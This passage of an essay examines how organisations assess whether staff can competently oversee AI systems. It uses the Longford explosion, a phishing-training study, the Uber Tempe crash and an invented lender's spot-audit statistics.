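Longford was probably not unusual. In the experience of HSE's inspectors, many hazardous sites had matrices but few had assessment methods. Wright and colleagues give no count, and practice may have improved since 2003. But the pattern is plausible, because drawing up a matrix can take an afternoon, while developing good assessments takes months.

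### Answers without understanding

Assessors often ask for what the course taught, in the words the course used, because such answers are quick to mark.

Some of the best measurements of the gap between how people answer questions and how they act at work come from cybersecurity. Earlier studies, mostly of university students, had found that people did better on security quizzes after training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of tests on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Phishing emails trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. The organisation sent its staff harmless imitations and recorded who clicked. The study found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the compulsory annual course and whether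 they clicked.

Employees who clicked also received training on the spot, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error page. This training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 percent. The email itself mattered far more, since the least convincing ones fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others fooled 30 percent or more. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

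The trial covered one employer, and resisting a phishing email is a different skill from overseeing AI. But many AI courses, like the annual security course, consist of online videos and a quiz, so an employer should not assume that they work any better.

A high pass rate can be misleading. More than 56 percent of recipients clicked at least once over the whole study, but only about 10 percent clicked in a typical test, so a manager might have concluded from one test that 90 percent of staff were competent. Another warning sign is several people giving the same answer in the same words.

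At Longford, a question about what happens to the exchanger after four hours without hot oil would have been harder to answer from memory. The lender also checks its general AI course by training half its staff a month before the other half and giving everyone the same practical test in between. If the two halves do equally well, the lender stops counting the course as evidence of competence.

### The criterion that nobody measured

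On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes an operator with a good record. She had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes, and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her, and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017, judging her on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

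During the fatal trip, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. The operator looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

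An assessor could truthfully have recorded that the operator had the required training, knowledge and experience. The hard part of the job was to keep watching a road on which almost nothing happened, and Uber rarely checked whether its operators were watching. Cameras inside the cars filmed them, but managers usually looked at the videos only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

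To find such a gap, the lender asks, for each role, whether someone could meet every criterion and still fail in the most dangerous way. A clerk who knows all the agent's weaknesses but watches films on the night shift would be one example. HSE's inspectors saw a related problem at chemical sites, where safety training was often about personal safety and had little to do with preventing major accidents.

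Random checks of ordinary work are better than checks that depend on a complaint. On one night in ten, at an unpredictable time, the lender sends its clerks a harmless test alarm and logs how long they take to respond. This is less intrusive than a camera, though it measures attention only at that moment. The task may also need to change. Before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Afterwards it brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

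### Good individual scores and a bad handover

A matrix usually has a row for each person, so it can easily omit work that depends on several people. At Longford, liquid in one vessel had risen above the range of the instruments during the night, and the vessel was unusually cold. The outgoing control room operator did not tell his replacement about either problem, and his log entries did not help. The night supervisor did not pass on the difficulties either. Alarms for high levels had become so frequent that operators treated them as a nuisance.

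A few minutes before the explosion, a production coordinator saw ice on the heat exchanger and asked the control room to adjust a control called TRC4. The operator thought he had said PRC4 and left TRC4 unchanged. The coordinator later said he had realised that an impact could break metal that was too cold. He had part of the necessary knowledge and tried to act on it, though it is unclear whether the adjustment would have prevented the explosion.

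A simple calculation shows how much good individual scores can leave out. Suppose that ending a fault at the lender takes three people: a clerk who notices it, a safety officer who makes the decision and an engineer who carries out the repair. Each does their own part correctly 95 percent of the time, and each of the two messages between them is complete and correct 80 percent of the time. If these events are independent, the whole response works only about 55 percent of the time:

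0.95³ × 0.8² ≈ 0.55

Even perfect individual performance would raise the response's success rate to only 64 percent. If the lender instead made each handover 95 percent reliable, the rate would rise to 77 percent.

Two signs of this weakness are incidents that start soon after a shift change and investigations that find somebody knew about the problem all along. The lender therefore runs one agent drill a year across a shift change. The fault appears ten minutes before the outgoing clerk leaves, and the incoming clerk must then be able to state what is wrong, what her colleague has done about it and what remains to be done. Anyone who receives a spoken instruction during the drill repeats it back. The lender records the result in the competence map for the pair, because a failure may not be either clerk's fault alone.

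### Skill without the means to use it

People can pass an assessment and still lack the information, time or authority to use their skill at work. Esso moved its plant engineers from the Longford area to Melbourne in 1992. According to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), the move made it harder for operators to draw on engineering knowledge and left the engineers with a poorer understanding of how the plant ran. It did not change the engineers' qualifications, so a matrix of those qualifications would have stayed the same.

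Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined the question of authority by stress-testing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a consumer lending setting. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four roles: a senior executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager and the owner of an AI system. In each role, it applied the framework to three difficult situations, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. It did this for both a conventional model that scores loan risk and an AI assistant that helps underwriters.

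A language model scored the test's 120 responses. A response had "governance value" if the work it described improved the organisation's ability to govern the system, for example by getting a warning to someone who could act on it.

| Simulated role | Understood the role and turned the framework into suitable tasks | Had governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Executive of a business line | 30 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
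| Middle manager | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

No human played any of the roles, so these figures describe what a language model writes when it plays a manager, not how often real managers fail to get a warning acted on. The scoring also rewarded a connection to authority, which gave the executives an advantage. Simons and Broniatowski do not conclude that executives reason better, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the scoring.

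The test is still useful for deciding where to look. One of the situations was a gradual drift towards over-reliance on the AI system. For the underwriters' assistant, none of the 20 responses about this drift received full credit for reducing the risk, although most described the system well enough for the framework to fit it. A real system owner could similarly notice that reviewers have stopped checking an assistant's summaries, but have no power to change how those reviewers work.

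Many unanswered warnings suggest that an organisation has this problem. Each quarter the lender picks one real warning and follows it from the person who raised it to any change that resulted. If the warning stopped with someone who lacked the authority to order a change, the lender either gives that person the authority or sends such warnings to someone who has it.

### Assessors with a reason to pass people

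Assessors can have reasons to pass people other than a shortage of staff. Some have a bonus that depends on how many staff qualify. Others have too many assessments to do, and failing someone takes longer because the assessor has to explain the result, agree an action plan and arrange another test. At Longford, "yes" was the easiest answer for both the assessor and the person being assessed.

Little research seems to have directly examined how much such incentives inflate results. Wright and colleagues report, however, that HSE's inspectors listed the independence of assessors among their concerns. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, stresses that assessors must be able to spend time with candidates to check their understanding fully, which is difficult when they have a quota to meet.

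Results that are too good can indicate lenient assessment. Suppose all twenty credit reviewers pass the planned test, which requires them to catch at least 16 of 20 errors. If each reviewer truly catches 90 percent of errors, all twenty would pass about 41 percent of the time, so the result would not be suspicious. If each catches 80 percent, all twenty would pass only about once in 10,000 times, and the lender would have good reason to have someone else re-mark the tests. The lender can also check whether passes become more common just before a deadline.

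The lender tests its assessors much as it tests its reviewers. Occasionally, a colleague deliberately makes a serious mistake in a drill, such as closing the chat window instead of stopping the agent. Assessors know that some performances are staged but not which ones. Any assessor who passes a staged failure must retrain before assessing again, and the lender reviews the passes they recently gave.

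### Failures that no criterion covers

The lender's criteria cannot cover a harm that is missing from its hazard list. Esso had studied the hazards of Longford's two newer gas plants in detail. Every year from 1995 to 1998, it budgeted for the same study of the oldest plant but never carried it out. A more limited assessment in 1994 had left many of the hazards to the planned study. An instruction to shut down part of the plant if the oil stopped flowing appeared in an out-of-date manual that operators no longer used, but not in the current documents.

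The Royal Commission noted that the people working on a leak near the exchanger that day had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford. The judge who sentenced Esso said only one man knew the danger, although the production coordinator seems to have had some idea of it too. The man the judge meant was a maintenance fitter who left the area just before the explosion. He had learned to recognise the danger in the Navy, so Esso's training records would not have helped identify the person who understood it best.

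The plant had also lost its oil flow four weeks earlier, on 28 August, without serious consequences. Nobody reported it, because in practice staff reported such upsets only if they caused injury or damage. The Commission believed that a report would probably have revealed the danger.

A list of criteria that stays the same through a year of near misses may be incomplete. For every near miss, the lender checks which criterion should have covered it, and writes a new one if there is none. It also runs one drill a year with a fault that is not on its hazard list. In the latest, the agent confirmed the right payment dates but sent them to the wrong customers. The clerk passed because she recognised that something was wrong, stopped the agent and called a safety officer. She did not have to find the cause. One drill cannot prepare her for every unfamiliar fault, but it gives her practice at acting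 before she has an explanation.

### The case for the matrix

Supporters of matrices can reply that a matrix is an index that helps people find the evidence, that a tick was never meant as proof, and that a blank cell gives managers something definite to discuss. Wright and colleagues describe other benefits of setting standards and assessing people against them. Staff learn what their work requires, managers may discover that they expect too much, and an organisation about to cut jobs can see which skills it must keep.

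Some of the cases support this reply. Esso carried out no risk assessment when it relocated its engineers from the Longford plant. If it had listed what they did for the plant and who would do it after they left, it might have noticed the gaps before the move. At Uber, there would have been little evidence to enter in a row for "keeps watching the road throughout the shift", and someone might have asked why nobody was watching the videos.

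The reply is less convincing for cells that already have a tick. At Longford, some ticks were based on an operator saying he understood. A single follow-up question could have exposed this, but managers have little reason to check a tick while other cells are still blank. Audits can also miss this kind of problem. About six months before the explosion, an assessment team reported that Esso had successfully applied its safety management system. The Royal Commission later concluded that the team's method was flawed.

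Records of the annual phishing course could have been complete and accurate, and managers would then have had no gap to discuss. Nor can a reader use an index to find a hazard that it doesn't list. The defence therefore holds for an organisation that regularly checks the cells it has ticked as well as those it has left blank.

### A spot audit

In a spot audit, an auditor randomly selects cells marked competent and asks the people concerned to demonstrate the activity. If a share *q* of the ticks is false and a demonstration always exposes a false one, the chance that a sample of *n* cells contains at least one false tick is

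1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the ticks are false, a random sample of 10 has a 65 percent chance of including at least one false tick, and a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance.

| Share of ticks that are false | Sample of 10 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A sample of 30 will probably reveal a widespread problem but could easily miss a small one. Even if all 30 people succeed, the share of false ticks could still be as high as 9.5 percent (the 95 percent upper bound), or 38 of the invented lender's roughly 400 ticks.

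Demonstrations are also imperfect. If each one exposes a false tick only 70 percent of the time, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 falls from 96 to 89 percent. Even if competent people each have a 96 percent chance of success, there is about a 71 percent chance that at least one of 30 will fail. A single failure should therefore lead to a second demonstration before anyone changes the matrix.

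HSE tells its inspectors to examine records, concentrate on safety-critical tasks, and talk to assessors and to new or trainee operators. New staff can be especially helpful because they remember what their assessment involved. The lender combines these checks with its random sample:

1. The outside auditor draws 30 cells by random number, so that managers cannot choose their best people.
2. Each person gets an hour's notice and uses their normal tools and access, on a copy of the system where a mistake could cause harm.
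3. The auditor asks the person to do the activity, then asks why one of the steps matters.
4. Anyone who fails tries again with a different case, under supervision until then if the activity is dangerous.
5. If the second attempt also fails, the auditor examines the original evidence and rechecks other ticks from the same assessor.

A random sample may include no cells for the executive or the safety officers, because they hold so few. The lender therefore adds one cell for each of them every year. Activities that take days to assess need a shorter demonstration. For example, a credit reviewer works through five files and explains two of her past overrides. This can reveal a serious gap but cannot replace the full test.

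In the lender's first audit, in November 2026, 27 of the 30 people succeeded at the first attempt and one more at the second. The other two were service clerks who could not correct a wrong payment date. Two false ticks in 30 suggest about 27 false ticks in the whole matrix, although the true number could be from about 3 to 88.

The same team leader had assessed both clerks. He was supposed to watch them correct several real cases, but he was short of time and instead asked them whether they knew the steps. The auditor rechecked the other twelve clerks the team leader had passed, and four of them could not correct cases either.
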